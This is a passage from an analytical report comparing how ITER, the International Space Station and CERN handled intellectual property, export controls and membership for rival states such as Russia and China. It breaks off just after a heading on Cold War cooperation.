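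The system also depends on companies' honesty, because a company that wants to keep an improvement to itself has a reason to call it background knowledge. According to ITER's *Intellectual property*, contractors declare their background knowledge when they negotiate a contract. The agencies record new inventions in a shared database, described in Takano (2016), *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property*.

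### A Russian coil under these rules

In November 2022 a ship left St Petersburg carrying Russia's poloidal field coil for ITER, a ring-shaped superconducting magnet about nine metres wide. It is one of six that control the shape and position of the fuel. Suppose that making it required a wire design that a Russian institute patented in the 1990s, an old secret recipe for the insulating resin, and a new way of winding the coil that engineers worked out for ITER. Suppose also that China wants to build a similar coil for a state-funded tokamak.

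The winding method is generated knowledge, so China gets a free licence to it. The wire patent is background knowledge, and China gets a free licence to that too, as long as ITER needs the design. China may also sub-license the patent to its universities and research institutes. The resin recipe is a background trade secret. The ITER Organization can have the recipe and the manuals in case it has to repair the coil, but it can't give them to China. China would have to buy a licence or a finished coil, on terms no worse than the owner offers other customers.

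A Chinese company that later wanted to use the winding method in a commercial fusion plant would have to pay for it. The company would have no right to use the method in a hospital scanner or a ship's motor, because the annex only encourages members to make deals for uses outside fusion.

Russian export controls could still make it hard for China to use the winding method. China has a licence to use it, but under Article 20 Russia does not have to send technology that its own laws forbid it to export. The licence might be of little use without the drawings.

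Under Annex 9.2, all licences survive a member's withdrawal. If Russia left, China would keep its rights to the Russian winding method, and Russia would keep its free licences to everything that American, European and Japanese companies had generated for ITER by then. Even an expulsion clause would have stopped only the sharing of new knowledge, unless the members had also rewritten the annex.

### Russia's membership since 2022

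After the invasion, the EU excluded Russian state institutions from research programmes, and CERN later ended its cooperation with Russia. ITER was "technically exempt" from the sanctions, according to Research Professional News' *France-based fusion project is technically exempt from sanctions over the war*. But a 200-tonne coil still had to get from Russia to France while European ports were closed to Russian ships. Leonardo Biagioni, a finance official at Europe's ITER agency, predicted that transport sanctions would "most likely" delay the project, as Science|Business' *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia* (2022) reported. The coil left in autumn 2022. Euronews' *Despite tensions, Russia is shipping a giant magnet to France* (2022) called ITER one of the last international science projects in which Russia still took part.

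Critics in the European Parliament pressed the Commission to end the arrangement. In May 2025 Teodorescu Måwe (2025), in *Russia's involvement in ITER*, called Russia's full membership deeply problematic but conceded that excluding one party would endanger the whole project. Dan Jørgensen, the EU energy commissioner, replied that a member can leave only voluntarily, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*. He also described Russia's influence as "minimised", according to a Euractiv account summarised by Ground News (2025). That may be fair for ordinary decisions, where Russia has one vote in nine, but not for decisions that need unanimity.

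Relations have since become closer. In June 2026 Barabaschi signed an agreement in St Petersburg with the Kurchatov Institute, which built the first tokamak in 1954. The agreement covers joint research, training and the supervision of doctoral students (ITER, 2026). Russia's science minister brought a 20-person delegation to Cadarache in July. In December the institute's president, Mikhail Kovalchuk, said the two sides had agreed that Russians would hold several posts in ITER's management, according to the Chinese service of the Russian state outlet Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, *俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位*, 2026).

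The same week, ITER's deputy head for science, Alain Bécoulet, told the Russian news agency TASS that if the Russian parts did not come, "we will get stuck, we will stop", according to Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026). Bécoulet was speaking at a conference in St Petersburg and had reason to flatter the hosts. The claim that nobody else supplies these parts is too strong if it means that nobody else could, since Japan and Europe also make gyrotrons. But replacing a supplier would mean new contracts, new tests and perhaps years of waiting, and the other members would have to pay for parts that Russia already owes.

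Ukrainian critics object more to what Russia gains from ITER than to the delays. European Pravda's *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026) describes ITER as a sanctions exception that gives Russia access to dual-use technology, and argues that the organization's legal immunities make sanctions harder to enforce. It also argues that Russia has strengthened its role as a supplier since the invasion. Russia's share of construction is still the one-eleventh that the members agreed on in 2006, but the other members' dependence on it has become more obvious.

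### Delay, cost and duplication

In 2006 the members hoped to build the machine for roughly €5 billion and start it in about 2016. ITER's current schedule, Baseline 2024, puts the first research operation in 2034 and fusion with deuterium and tritium in 2039. Cost estimates vary, partly because members pay in components and keep their own accounts. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) gives €22 billion, while Harici's report gives about €19 billion.

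Having rivals as members explains little of this delay. In late 2022 ITER disclosed that the edges of some vacuum vessel sectors did not match well enough to weld and that cooling pipes on the thermal shields had cracked. Crews had to lift out a module they had already installed. Suppliers in South Korea, which is not a strategic rival of the United States, Europe or Japan, had made both the sectors and the shields. The pandemic also slowed work, and the French nuclear regulator held up assembly. The earlier dispute over the site, which took up a year and a half of the negotiations, was between Europe and Japan.

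Russia's membership has created more risk of delay than documented delay. The European Parliament warned that it brought a "high risk of delays and higher costs", according to Parltrack, a database of parliamentary documents. Research Professional News' *Moscow "assures us of their full support", says nuclear fusion project* reported that ITER disputed a similar suggestion from the EU's auditors. Barabaschi admitted in 2024 that tension between Russia and the West had caused "some difficulties". So far, recent evidence favours ITER. On 25 and 26 November 2026 its crews lowered the seventh of nine modules into place, about six months ahead of Baseline 2024, and they expect to install the last in the first half of 2027. However, ITER had already reset its schedule, and the Russian parts still to come could delay the project.

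In-kind procurement probably accounts for more of the cost. It requires several production lines where one might do, and it leaves the ITER Organization to fit together parts from suppliers it did not choose and cannot easily replace. Rivalry contributed to this arrangement, since no member wanted to depend on another's factories for a future energy source. But Europe and Japan struck the same kind of bargain with each other, and a fusion project with only allies would probably have divided the work in much the same way.

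The delays have also given every member more power. The treaty runs for 35 years, until October 2042, and reserves the last five for shutting the reactor down unless France agrees to a shorter period. On that schedule, ITER would be shutting down in 2039, when its main experiments are due to begin. The Council can extend the treaty by up to ten years, but only by a unanimous decision at least six years before the treaty expires. So the main experiments can go ahead as planned only if every member, including Russia, China and the United States, agrees to an extension by October 2036.

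### How far fusion is from the military

Rivals could agree to share so much because magnetic fusion, the kind ITER uses, had little immediate military value, and a tokamak cannot be made into a weapon. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union declassified their magnetic fusion research in 1958, during the Cold War, so by 2006 little of it was still secret.

In inertial fusion, the other main approach, lasers crush a small pellet of fuel until it ignites, which reproduces on a tiny scale some of the physics of a hydrogen bomb. The United States kept much of this research secret into the 1990s and built its largest inertial facility mainly to maintain its nuclear weapons without testing them. The world has more than 100 magnetic fusion facilities and fewer than 20 inertial ones, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). ITER's members were pursuing the same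 source of energy as the weapons laboratories, but they used magnetic fusion, which they could share at an acceptable risk.

Tritium is a harder case because nuclear-armed states use a few grams of it to increase the yield of a warhead, and they must keep making more because half of it decays every 12 years or so. ITER will handle kilograms of tritium and test ways of producing it. This would matter most to a state that had none, but the United States, Russia, China, India and France already have their own. The Commission reasoned in 2006 that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not apply, since fusion uses no fissionable material, but it accepted that some ITER technologies could be dual use, which Article 20 was meant to address.

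The components are more of a concern than the fuel. International export-control lists include some kinds of superconducting wire, and Russia built a plant at Glazov to make such wire for ITER, with a capacity of 30 tonnes a year according to Harici. Sputnik's report describes the creation of a superconductor industry as Russia's greatest benefit from the project. Russia acquired this industry because ITER gave it superconductors to make, and it did not have to learn anyone's secrets. Rosatom, which owns the plant, also helps to run Russia's nuclear weapons complex and supplies conventional arms to its military, as RUSI's *Rosatom is a Military Supplier* points out. None of this shows that the Glazov wire has gone into weapons, and hospital scanners and particle accelerators use superconducting wire too.

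Fusion's commercial value has changed more since 2006 than its military value. Visiting Cadarache in September 2026, Jørgensen called fusion "a key strategic technology for Europe" and said the EU wanted to be the first to commercialize it, according to ITER's *A key strategic technology for Europe*. China also wants to be first. It is building its own, smaller deuterium-tritium tokamak in Hefei, and its state institutes can use whatever Europe's contractors have invented for ITER free of charge.

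## The International Space Station: Russia admitted, China kept out

The United States, Russia, Canada, Japan and a group of European states built the International Space Station (ISS), an orbiting laboratory where crews have lived continuously since November 2000. Space stations are closer to military work than ITER, whose members could share a great deal because nobody can turn a tokamak into a weapon. The companies that build space stations often build missiles too, and a country that learns to launch heavy modules reliably also learns something about launching warheads.

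The United States invited Russia to join the International Space Station in 1993, less than two years after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Russia has been a full partner ever since. The United States never invited its other main rival, China, and since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from working bilaterally with China without special clearance.

### Why the United States wanted Russia

The station began as a project among allies. Ronald Reagan announced it in 1984, and Canada, Japan and the European partners signed an agreement with the United States in 1988. By 1993 the station, then called Freedom, was still a design, and some of Bill Clinton's advisers wanted to cancel it. That June the House of Representatives voted 216 to 215 to keep funding it.

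Russia had experience that NASA lacked. Its Mir station had been in orbit since 1986, and Russia was planning a replacement. In March 1993 the heads of the Russian Space Agency and of Energia, the company that led Russia's crewed programme, wrote to NASA proposing a joint station that could save "billions of dollars". This history of the talks comes from *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar, 2001), an assessment that NASA commissioned but did not control.

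NASA's own team produced three designs that June, none of which relied much on Russian hardware. But a review panel advised flying the station in an orbit tilted at 51.6 degrees to the equator, which Russian rockets could reach from their launch site in Kazakhstan. The American shuttle could carry less to that orbit, but there would be a second way to reach and leave the station if the shuttle fleet was grounded, as it was after the loss of Columbia in 2003.

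The administration's other reasons had little to do with the station. American intelligence agencies feared that unpaid Russian rocket engineers would sell their skills to governments building missiles, and a joint station would give them civilian work. It would also send dollars to Russia, support Boris Yeltsin against his opponents in parliament and let Russia keep a symbol of great-power status. Russian membership also helped the station in Congress. A year after the station survived by one vote, the redesigned version passed the House by more than a hundred.

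### The price: an engine sale to India

The United States had one demand, which concerned a Russian rocket deal with India. Glavkosmos, a Russian trading company, had agreed in the early 1990s to sell India two cryogenic rocket engines, which burn extremely cold liquid fuel, and the technology to make more. Washington considered this a breach of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement from 1987 under which supplier states limit exports that could help others build missiles. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on Glavkosmos and the Indian space agency.

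Russia, which was not a member of the regime, argued that such a specialised engine was hard to convert into a weapon. According to India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face*, Indian scientists pointed out that no country had ever powered a ballistic missile with a liquid-hydrogen engine, because fuelling one takes too long. The Americans objected most to the manufacturing know-how, as the Defense Science Board would have predicted.

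At their summit in April 1993 Yeltsin suggested to Clinton that Russia might cancel the sale in return for compensation. By Logsdon's account, the Americans answered that the station and access to the satellite launch market were compensation enough. Viktor Chernomyrdin, the Russian prime minister, was due in Washington in June to sign agreements. He postponed the trip after the administration made clear that no progress was possible while the engine sale stood, though an official who briefed reporters in September described the delay as a mutual decision to take more time. Washington then threatened wider sanctions that would have shut Russia out of commercial launches. On 15 July Russia agreed to follow the regime's rules and to deliver the engines without the technology.

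The United States and Russia signed their agreements on 2 September 1993. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official* (1993), the official put the memorandum on missile technology "at the head of the list", above the statement on the station. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Build Space Station*, the United States promised $400 million over four years for Russian services and let Russia launch more Western satellites. The station's partners formally invited Russia to join on 6 December, and it accepted eleven days later.

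Russia probably gained from the exchange. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal* put the Indian contract at an estimated $350 million. Yuri Koptev, the head of the Russian Space Agency, told parliament that staying on good terms with the United States would bring in about $600 million, though he was defending the decision at the time. Many deputies weren't persuaded. One group accused the government of trading the country's interests for American political support, and parliament claimed the right to ratify the missile commitment.

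It is less clear how much know-how the bargain kept from India. Russia eventually agreed to sell India seven complete engines and no technology. But The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India* reported that, according to some Indian space scientists, their colleagues had already obtained the drawings from Russian experts. Even if they had, India did not successfully fly its own cryogenic engine until January 2014. This fits the Defense Science Board's view that drawings transfer much less know-how than people do. American pressure probably delayed India by years but did not stop it.

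### Whether the station kept Russian engineers out of the missile trade

In late 2000, Logsdon and Millar asked ten specialists on Russia and security policy whether the political goals had been met. Most thought the goals had been met within the space industry. Hardly any major Russian contractor on the station had been publicly implicated in serious export violations. The Russian Space Agency had set up an export-control department and trained staff at most of its 104 facilities, and it had recently turned down a contract with Taiwan. Other parts of Russian industry, above all nuclear power, had a worse record on Iran.

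This evidence calls for caution, partly because the participants spoke without attribution and a reader can't tell who made which judgment. At least one of the ten had also helped design the policy in the White House. The comparison between firms is weakened by the possibility that those that won American contracts, though they had more to lose from a scandal, were better run and more outward-looking to begin with. One participant thought that Russian officials had exaggerated the danger of emigrating scientists to attract dollars. Another pointed out that the basic technology of ballistic missiles was fifty years old and available from many sources.

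Several participants warned that the money sustained an industry that also served the Russian military, and that engineers could apply what they learned on civilian projects to military ones. Washington had knowingly accepted this risk. One participant argued that the United States should fear Russia's weakness more than its strength, but added that military spillover could become a much more serious issue "down the road".

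In 2000 Congress barred NASA from buying station services from Russia unless the president certified that Russia was working to stop missile and weapons transfers to Iran. By 2005 NASA needed seats on Russian spacecraft badly enough that Congress granted an exception, which it kept extending. The United States had used the station to influence Russian exports, but within a few years it needed Russian help too much to withhold the money.

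### What each partner keeps under the 1998 agreement

The partners signed the Intergovernmental Agreement in Washington on 29 January 1998. The Dutch government published the full text as *Verdrag tussen Canada, Lidstaten van het Europees Ruimte-Agentschap, Japan, de Russische Federatie* (1998). According to the Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database, the agreement took effect between the United States and Russia on 27 March 2001, more than two years after the first modules reached orbit.

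The agreement gives the United States the "lead role" in overall management (Article 1). NASA signed a separate memorandum with each of the other agencies that sets out what happens when the partners can't reach a consensus. Russia therefore has less formal power than it has in ITER, where it can veto the budget, but far more control over its own hardware. Under Article 5, each partner registers the modules it provides and keeps "jurisdiction and control" over them and over its own nationals on board, so a Russian module is legally Russian in much the way that a Russian ship is.

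The same principle covers inventions. For patent purposes, Article 21 treats anything done in a module as done in the country that registered it, so a cosmonaut's discovery in the American laboratory falls under American patent law. Unlike ITER's members, the partners don't automatically receive licences to one another's inventions. They also try to avoid paying one another (Article 15) by contributing modules, flights and services and bartering what is left over.

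Under the space station agreement, a partner needs the other partners' consent to sell its equipment on board to a non-partner or to let a non-partner use its laboratory (Articles 6 and 9). Members of the European Space Agency can join the agreement by simply signing up (Article 25), but any other country would need an amendment, with the written consent of every government in the agreement (Article 27). So either the United States or Russia could always have kept China out.

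Any partner may leave with one year's notice (Article 28). A partner that leaves owes no exit payment comparable to ITER's, but must keep protecting restricted data it received as a member. Canada supplies the station's robotic arm and, if it left, would have to give the United States the hardware, drawings, software and spare parts needed to keep the arm working, in return for compensation. Russia has no such duty, although the station could last much longer without the arm than without Russia's thrusters.

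The agreement has no clause for expelling or suspending a partner. The other partners could try to end the agreement with Russia under general treaty law, but Russian property would still be attached to the middle of their station.

### What engineers could tell one another

Article 19 requires agencies to transfer the technical data and goods that both sides consider necessary for the receiving agency's share of the work. The sender may mark data as restricted for export-control or commercial reasons, and the receiver may then use it only for the station and only within the named agency and its contractors. Agencies transfer classified material only if both sides agree. As in Galileo and ITER, no agency has to transfer anything that its national law forbids.

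Suppose that a converter that feeds American electricity to the Russian modules keeps shutting down. An American engineer can tell a Russian colleague which voltage to expect, which pin carries it and what the unit does when it overloads, because partners should normally share interface and safety information without restriction. If the Russian engineer needs the circuit diagram to find the fault, NASA can send it with a notice restricting its use. The Americans don't share how their factory makes the transistors, because nobody needs to know that to fix the converter.

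The duty to share in Article 19 covers only the agencies, but most of the people who built and ran the station worked for companies such as Boeing and Energia. For exchanges between companies, the partners promise to encourage transfers and to process requests quickly, and national law decides the rest. For most of the years when the partners were assembling the station, the U.S. State Department's list of arms included detailed design and production data for spacecraft. An American contractor generally needed a State Department agreement before advising foreign engineers, whether in writing or aloud in a meeting.

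These rules protected know-how, but in 2007 an independent safety task force requested by Congress warned that they threatened the safe operation of the station, because contractors made up most of the operations staff and could not deal freely with their foreign counterparts. Partners can usually wait for a licence to discuss a design, but there may not be time to get one when a fault occurs in orbit.

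### Power from one side, thrust from the other

The station's Russian and American halves cannot easily operate without each other. Thin air constantly slows the station, so it sinks by roughly two kilometres a month and engines have to push it back up. Most of that thrust comes from Russian engines, either on the Zvezda service module or on the Progress cargo ships that dock with it. American gyroscopes, which are heavy spinning wheels, keep the station pointing the right way without using fuel, but they gradually reach their limit and Russian thrusters then have to reset them. Large American solar arrays supply most of the electricity, including much of what the Russian modules use.

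| Function | Who provided it at first | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the orbit | Russia | American cargo ships showed in 2022 and 2024 that they could do part of the job |
| Keeping the station steady | American gyroscopes, with Russian thrusters to reset them | Little |
| Electricity | Mostly the United States, with some Russian panels | Little |
| Carrying crews | Both | Only Russia from 2011 to 2020, then both again |

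The American government hadn't planned to depend on Russia this heavily. In September 1993 the White House official called the Russian contribution a "bonus" to a station that America would build anyway. By 1998 the agreement described American and Russian modules together as the station's foundation. This dependence delayed the station. Russia was short of money and launched Zvezda in July 2000, more than two years late, while the finished modules waited in orbit. NASA ordered a substitute propulsion module from an American naval laboratory in case Zvezda never came, but did not need to fly it.

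Mutual dependence works as a safeguard because a partner that leaves loses the station too, but it also exposes each partner to the other's mistakes. In July 2021 the thrusters of a newly docked Russian laboratory, Nauka, fired by accident and turned the station out of position for about 45 minutes, until controllers used other Russian engines to counter them.

### Two wars

When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most contact with the Russian government but exempted the station. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian deputy prime minister whom the United States had sanctioned, suggested that the Americans send their astronauts up by trampoline. In May he announced that Russia would not extend the station's life past 2020, and claimed that the Russian half could work alone while the American half could not. The threat had some force, because NASA had retired its shuttles in 2011 and was paying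 around $70 million for each Soyuz seat. But Russia wanted those payments, and in February 2015 its space agency agreed to continue until 2024.

The invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a harder test. Rogozin, who by then headed the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, asked who would save the station from falling on the United States or Europe if cooperation ended. He stopped sales of rocket engines to American companies. In July cosmonauts posed on board with the flags of Russia's two proxy republics in eastern Ukraine, and NASA publicly rebuked them. None of this interrupted the station's operations. Mark Vande Hei, an American astronaut, had come home on a Soyuz in March as planned.

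A comparison with a Mars rover mission suggests that dependence kept the station partnership going. The European Space Agency and Roscosmos had built the mission together and planned to launch it in September 2022. The European agency suspended it that March, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, and later found other partners, but it kept working with Roscosmos aboard the station. Suspending the rover mission delayed it by years and cost Europe a lot of money, but no crew's safety depended on it.

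The two agencies then formalized this dependence. On 15 July 2022, the day Vladimir Putin dismissed Rogozin, they announced a seat exchange in which Russians would fly on American capsules and Americans on Soyuz, without either side paying. They wanted to keep at least one American and one Russian aboard if either country's spacecraft was grounded. Frank Rubio went up on a Soyuz that September, and Anna Kikina flew on a SpaceX Crew Dragon two weeks later. The exchange also exposed crew members to faults in the other country's spacecraft. Rubio's Soyuz sprang a coolant leak in December, and he had to wait for a replacement, which brought him home after 371 days in space.

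Russia announced later that July that it would leave "after 2024", and in 2023 it agreed to stay until 2028. The latest extension came in July 2026, when Dmitry Bakanov, the current head of Roscosmos, said the two countries would run the station through 2030, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). The Russian government says the countries have worked out a joint programme to wind the station down late in 2030. The two countries also discussed shared technical standards for the separate stations that each may build next.

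These commitments are still fairly loose. Nobody signed any documents in July, according to *Россия и США договорились продолжить совместную работу на МКС до 2030 года* (2026), a report by Звезда, the Russian defence ministry's television channel. Air leaks aboard the ageing station have also strained relations between the agencies. Anadolu Ajansı's *Rusya ve ABD'nin ISS'ye karşılıklı uçuş programı 2030'a uzatıldı* reports that in October Bakanov said the agencies had extended the seat exchange to 2030 at the Americans' request, and that a deputy prime minister spoke of talks on running the station until 2032.

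The station seems to have had little influence outside space. Logsdon and Millar's participants found that its effects weakened with distance from the space industry, and one predicted that "when the going gets tough, the influence of particular programs will be minimal." Russia later annexed Crimea and invaded Ukraine while its cosmonauts were living on the station with Americans. Mutual dependence protected the station and required both governments to keep it out of their dispute.

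### Satellites, rockets and the Cox Report

China's exclusion began with commercial satellites. From 1990, American companies sent satellites to China for launch on its cheap Long March rockets. The US government had guards watch the satellites at the launch site so that Chinese engineers couldn't examine them. Several launches failed, and the American manufacturer Hughes helped to investigate the earlier failures. After a Long March carrying a satellite built by another American firm, Loral, crashed in February 1996, insurers wanted an independent review. A committee led by Loral sent its findings on the rocket's guidance system to China without a licence.

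The guards had protected the sealed satellite, but the useful knowledge reached China through advice on why the rocket failed. A House committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, concluded that this advice could improve Chinese missiles as well as launchers. The committee approved its report unanimously and published a declassified version in May 1999. The report also accused China of stealing designs for American nuclear warheads, a charge that helped to end exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories.

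Congress voted in October 1998, while the committee was still at work, to put commercial satellites back on the State Department's arms list, so the committee's report gets too much credit for the change. After the rule took effect in March 1999, American satellites and foreign ones with American parts could not in practice be launched in China. Loral and Hughes later paid settlements of $20 million and $32 million. In 1999, scholars at Stanford criticised the report for factual errors and for overstating what China had gained, mainly in the chapters on nuclear weapons.

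As a side effect, the rules led European manufacturers to design satellites without American parts and launch some of them in China. In 2013 Congress allowed the president to move most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's looser list, but it kept the ban on sending them to China.

### The Wolf Amendment

In October 2007 Li Xueyong, a vice-minister of science, said that China hoped to become the station's seventeenth member country. Russia and some Europeans were open to the idea, but the United States was not. In October 2010 the NASA administrator, Charles Bolden, went to Beijing to discuss cooperation in human spaceflight. The trip angered Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who had long criticized China's record on human rights and religious freedom. The following January, Wolf became chair of the House subcommittee on NASA's budget.

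In April 2011 Wolf added a clause to a spending law barring NASA and the White House science office from using their funds to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China or a Chinese-owned company, or to host official Chinese visitors at NASA facilities. Because the clause is part of a spending law, it lapses unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done every year. The science office met Chinese officials in May 2011, and government auditors found that this broke the law.

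The clause has never restricted multilateral work. Later versions also allow a bilateral activity if NASA consults the FBI and then certifies the activity to Congress in advance. NASA must certify that the activity poses no risk of transferring technology or data with security implications to China, and that it won't knowingly involve officials whom the United States has linked to human rights abuses. NASA has used this exception for a few activities, such as observing the landing site of a Chinese lunar probe in 2019 and exchanging orbital data in 2021 so that the two countries' Mars spacecraft wouldn't collide.

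The clause doesn't mention Chinese individuals, but NASA has sometimes acted as though it did. In 2013 the organisers of a conference on planets around other stars at NASA's Ames centre in California turned away researchers because they were Chinese nationals. Several American astronomers announced a boycott. Wolf himself wrote to Bolden that the law did not restrict individuals or multilateral meetings, and NASA reversed the decision. Part of the confusion came from a separate freeze on visitors from China and some other countries, which NASA had imposed that spring after a spying scare at another centre.

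The clause has had odd results on the station as well. The Alpha Magnetic Spectrometer, a particle detector that a shuttle carried up in May 2011, has a magnet made in China. NASA accepted it because the project was multinational, but Chinese journalists could not attend the launch. In 2017 the Beijing Institute of Technology got a biology experiment onto the American side of the station by paying a private company, Nanoracks, to fly it.

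Since then China has collected lunar samples that American scientists want. Its Chang'e-5 probe returned 1.7 kilograms of soil in 2020, and Chang'e-6 returned the first samples from the far side in 2024. Foreign researchers can apply to borrow the samples. In late 2023 NASA notified Congress and told American scientists that they could apply for Chang'e-5 material, and in April 2025 China named Brown and Stony Brook universities among the seven foreign borrowers.

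In September 2025 NASA went further than the amendment required. It barred Chinese nationals with American visas, including contractors and students who had been working on its research, from its facilities, materials and computer networks. Wolf had disowned a similar ban in 2013, when it applied to conferences.

The White House budget office has proposed a rule that would in effect extend the ban beyond NASA to every federal agency and every scientist with federal money, according to *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that recounts Washington Post reporting. The office received almost half a million comments, and about 88% of the 50,000 that the Post analysed were negative. It postponed the rule's start from October to December 2026. A pending bill in Congress would put the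 restrictions on NASA into a standalone law with a narrow exception, according to PolicyRisk's *Frank Wolf Space Security Act*.

### China's own station

Space Daily's *China was effectively shut out of the International Space Station* (2026) presents the Chinese station, Tiangong, as a result of the Wolf Amendment, but the dates don't support this.

| Date | American restrictions | Chinese human spaceflight |
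|---|---|---|
| September 1992 | | Leaders approve a three-stage programme that ends in a space station |
| 1999 | Satellites return to the arms list; the Cox Report appears | First uncrewed test of the Shenzhou spacecraft |
| October 2003 | | First astronaut, Yang Liwei |
| September 2010 | | Government approves construction of the station |
| April 2011 | Wolf Amendment | |
| September 2011 | | Launch of Tiangong-1, a small test laboratory |
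| September 2016 | | Launch of Tiangong-2, a second test laboratory |
| April 2021 | | Launch of Tianhe, the station's core module |
| 2022 | | Two laboratory modules complete the station |
| September 2025 | NASA cuts off Chinese nationals | |

When Wolf wrote his clause, China had been planning a station for almost twenty years and had approved its construction seven months earlier. Tiangong-1 launched five months after the amendment, which was too little time for engineers to have designed and built it. Similarly, BeiDou was under way before Europe pushed China out of Galileo. At most, exclusion from the ISS closed off an option that some Chinese officials would also have liked.

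China's finished station weighs roughly a fifth as much as the ISS and holds three people, or six during a change of crew. Crews have occupied it continuously since June 2022. In 2019 China and the United Nations space office chose nine experiments for it, involving institutions from 17 countries. The European Space Agency, whose astronauts had trained with Chinese colleagues in 2017, said in 2023 that it had neither the budget nor the political approval to send them to the station. In 2025 Pakistan signed up to send an astronaut.

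### Whether the amendment has been worth it

Defenders of the amendment can point to a difference between the two rivals. Yeltsin put Russia's crewed programme under a civilian agency in 1992, which gave NASA a partner outside the military. China's military still runs its astronaut programme, so a joint project would mean working with it, even if a civilian agency signed the agreement. Loral's review also showed how easily engineers reveal more than their employers intended when they help explain a failure. The Washington Examiner editorial *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* (2026) argues that China still exploits NASA's work because the government does not enforce the amendment strictly.

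The critics' best point is that the ban doesn't cover the most important channels for technology transfer. In the mid-1990s Russia reportedly sold China spacecraft technology, including equipment from the Soyuz, and trained two Chinese astronauts near Moscow. One of Logsdon and Millar's participants called the Shenzhou "clearly an upgrade of the Soyuz vehicle" and worried that similar transfers were going on unnoticed. The United States was paying Russia for its space expertise while Russia was selling some of the same expertise to China. An American rule couldn't stop those sales, just as Galileo's agreement with China couldn't restrict a Swiss clockmaker.

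A second drawback of excluding China is lost influence. The offer of a place on the station persuaded Russia to accept the missile rules, and Congress has left NASA with almost nothing similar to offer China. The comparison is limited, though, because Russia in 1993 was poor and had experience that NASA wanted, so both sides gained at once. China in 2011 had money and had flown only three crewed missions, so NASA would probably have taught more than it learned. China now has more to offer, including far-side lunar samples and years of experience running its own station, but the amendment makes it harder for American scientists to learn from either.

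The amendment probably had little effect on Chinese progress, because there was little bilateral work to stop. The export rules of 1999 already blocked hardware and design data, and Chinese launch companies lost most of their Western customers for years as a result. Even so, China made 68 orbital launch attempts in 2024, more than any country except the United States. No one can say whether it would have progressed faster with NASA's help, since its money, its Russian purchases and its own engineers explain most of what it built. It is equally unclear whether exclusion sped China up, because the main decisions came before the amendment.

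The ISS is due to close around 2030, and American companies are meant to have private stations ready by then. If those stations are late, Tiangong will be the only permanently crewed station in orbit, as Space Daily notes. Under current law, NASA would need to certify to Congress that there was no security risk before it could even plan with China to send an astronaut there.

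## CERN: open physics and the end of cooperation with Russia

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, collides particles at high energy to find out what matter is made of. Its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), has four big detectors, ATLAS, CMS, ALICE and LHCb. Physicists used two of them to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. CERN's community includes about 17,000 people of more than 110 nationalities, according to *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (World Nuclear News, 2024). Most of them work for universities and institutes elsewhere and use CERN's machines or data.

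Soviet and then Russian physicists worked with CERN for almost seventy years. CERN's agreement with Russia allowed CERN to end the cooperation. CERN gave notice because of the war in Ukraine, and the agreement ended on 30 November 2024. By contrast, the treaties for ITER and the space station contain no clause for removing Russia, and Europe gradually excluded China from Galileo without terminating any agreement.

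### Open results and no military work

Twelve European states signed CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which limits the laboratory to research of "a pure scientific and fundamental character". Article II rules out work "for military requirements" and requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

These two rules remove most of the problems that the negotiators of Galileo and ITER faced. Everyone can read the results, so they give members no advantage over outsiders, and nobody has to decide which members may see them. American export rules exempt fundamental research for similar reasons.

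Under Article III, members must help people and scientific information move between countries, but no member has to share information it already has if it thinks doing so would harm its security. Members also keep their own visa laws. Because each government can keep its secrets at home, CERN has little need to compartmentalize information inside the laboratory.

Even in open physics, people learn things that never appear in a paper. A physicist who spends ten years building detectors in Geneva learns how to make electronics that survive radiation and how to run large superconducting magnets. The Defense Science Board would have ranked that kind of contact far above publication as a way to transfer technology. CERN's members accept this transfer because they consider the field harmless enough, much as ITER's members did with magnetic fusion.

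### Ranks of participation

Each member state has one vote on CERN's governing Council, however much it pays. The Council must agree unanimously to admit a new member, and since 2010 any state in the world has been able to apply. Ranks below full membership carry fewer rights, as CERN explains in its guide to participation. CERN's *Our Member States* lists the states that currently hold them.

| Rank | Who holds it | Place on the Council |
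|---|---|---|
| Member | 25 states, all European except Israel | Attends every session and votes |
| Associate member | 11 states, including Ukraine, India, Pakistan and Brazil | Attends all but closed sessions, no vote |
| Observer | The United States, Japan, the European Union and UNESCO | Attends open sessions, no vote |
| Non-member with a cooperation agreement | More than 40 states and territories, including China and Iran | None |

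The ranks overlap, since the United States and Japan also have cooperation agreements. Under CERN's 2019 rules, a state can become an observer only by making a "substantial" contribution to a major project. It may then also attend and speak in restricted discussions of that project.

A country's membership status at CERN affects its say in governing the laboratory more than its physicists' access to the research. To join an experiment, an institute and its funding agency sign a memorandum of understanding that sets the money, equipment and staff they will provide. Their physicists then work on the experiment's data alongside everyone else. A rival state can therefore take full part in the science without any say in how the laboratory is run. In ITER, by contrast, Russia has a vote and several vetoes.

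Russia was an observer with a cooperation agreement. The Council discussed its response to the war in closed session, which only members may attend. Russia's mission in Geneva told The Geneva Observer that it could not see which countries wanted to keep scientific ties (*The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia*, 2024). Neither Russia nor Ukraine, an associate member since 2016, had a vote.

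### Cooperation through the Cold War

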